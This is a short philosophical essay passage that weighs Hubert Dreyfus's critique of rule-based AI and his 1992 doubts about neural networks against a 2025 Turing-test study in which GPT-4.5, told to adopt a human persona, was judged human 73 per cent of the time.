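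In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Hubert Dreyfus argued that AI researchers assumed all intelligent behaviour follows rules that someone could write down. He thought this assumption might hold for games and algebra, but not for everyday activities that are regular without being governed by rules. His main example was understanding ordinary language, where the sense of a sentence depends on the situation. In his view, people understand sentences because they have bodies, needs and a familiar world, not because they look up facts and apply rules to them.

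Dreyfus was largely right about the programs he criticised. Researchers spent decades trying to write down common sense as facts and rules, and the resulting programs remained brittle. The systems that now converse most fluently are neural networks that learned from examples. Dreyfus took such networks more seriously than rule-based programs, but in a new introduction to his book in 1992 he suggested that a network would have to share our needs, emotions and bodily abilities to generalise as we do.

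Language models trained mainly on text are evidence against that prediction. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported an experiment in which judges exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine for five minutes, then said which they thought was the person. Judges picked the language model GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time when it was instructed to adopt a human persona. They picked ELIZA, which Long describes as searching a user's statements for key words to build its replies, 23 per cent of the time. A machine with no body can evidently handle a good deal of context in conversation.

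A supporter of Dreyfus could say that a short typed conversation uses only a small part of what people know how to do, and that a longer test, or one with physical tasks, would expose what a machine lacks. That may be so, but she would have to name a task and accept the result.
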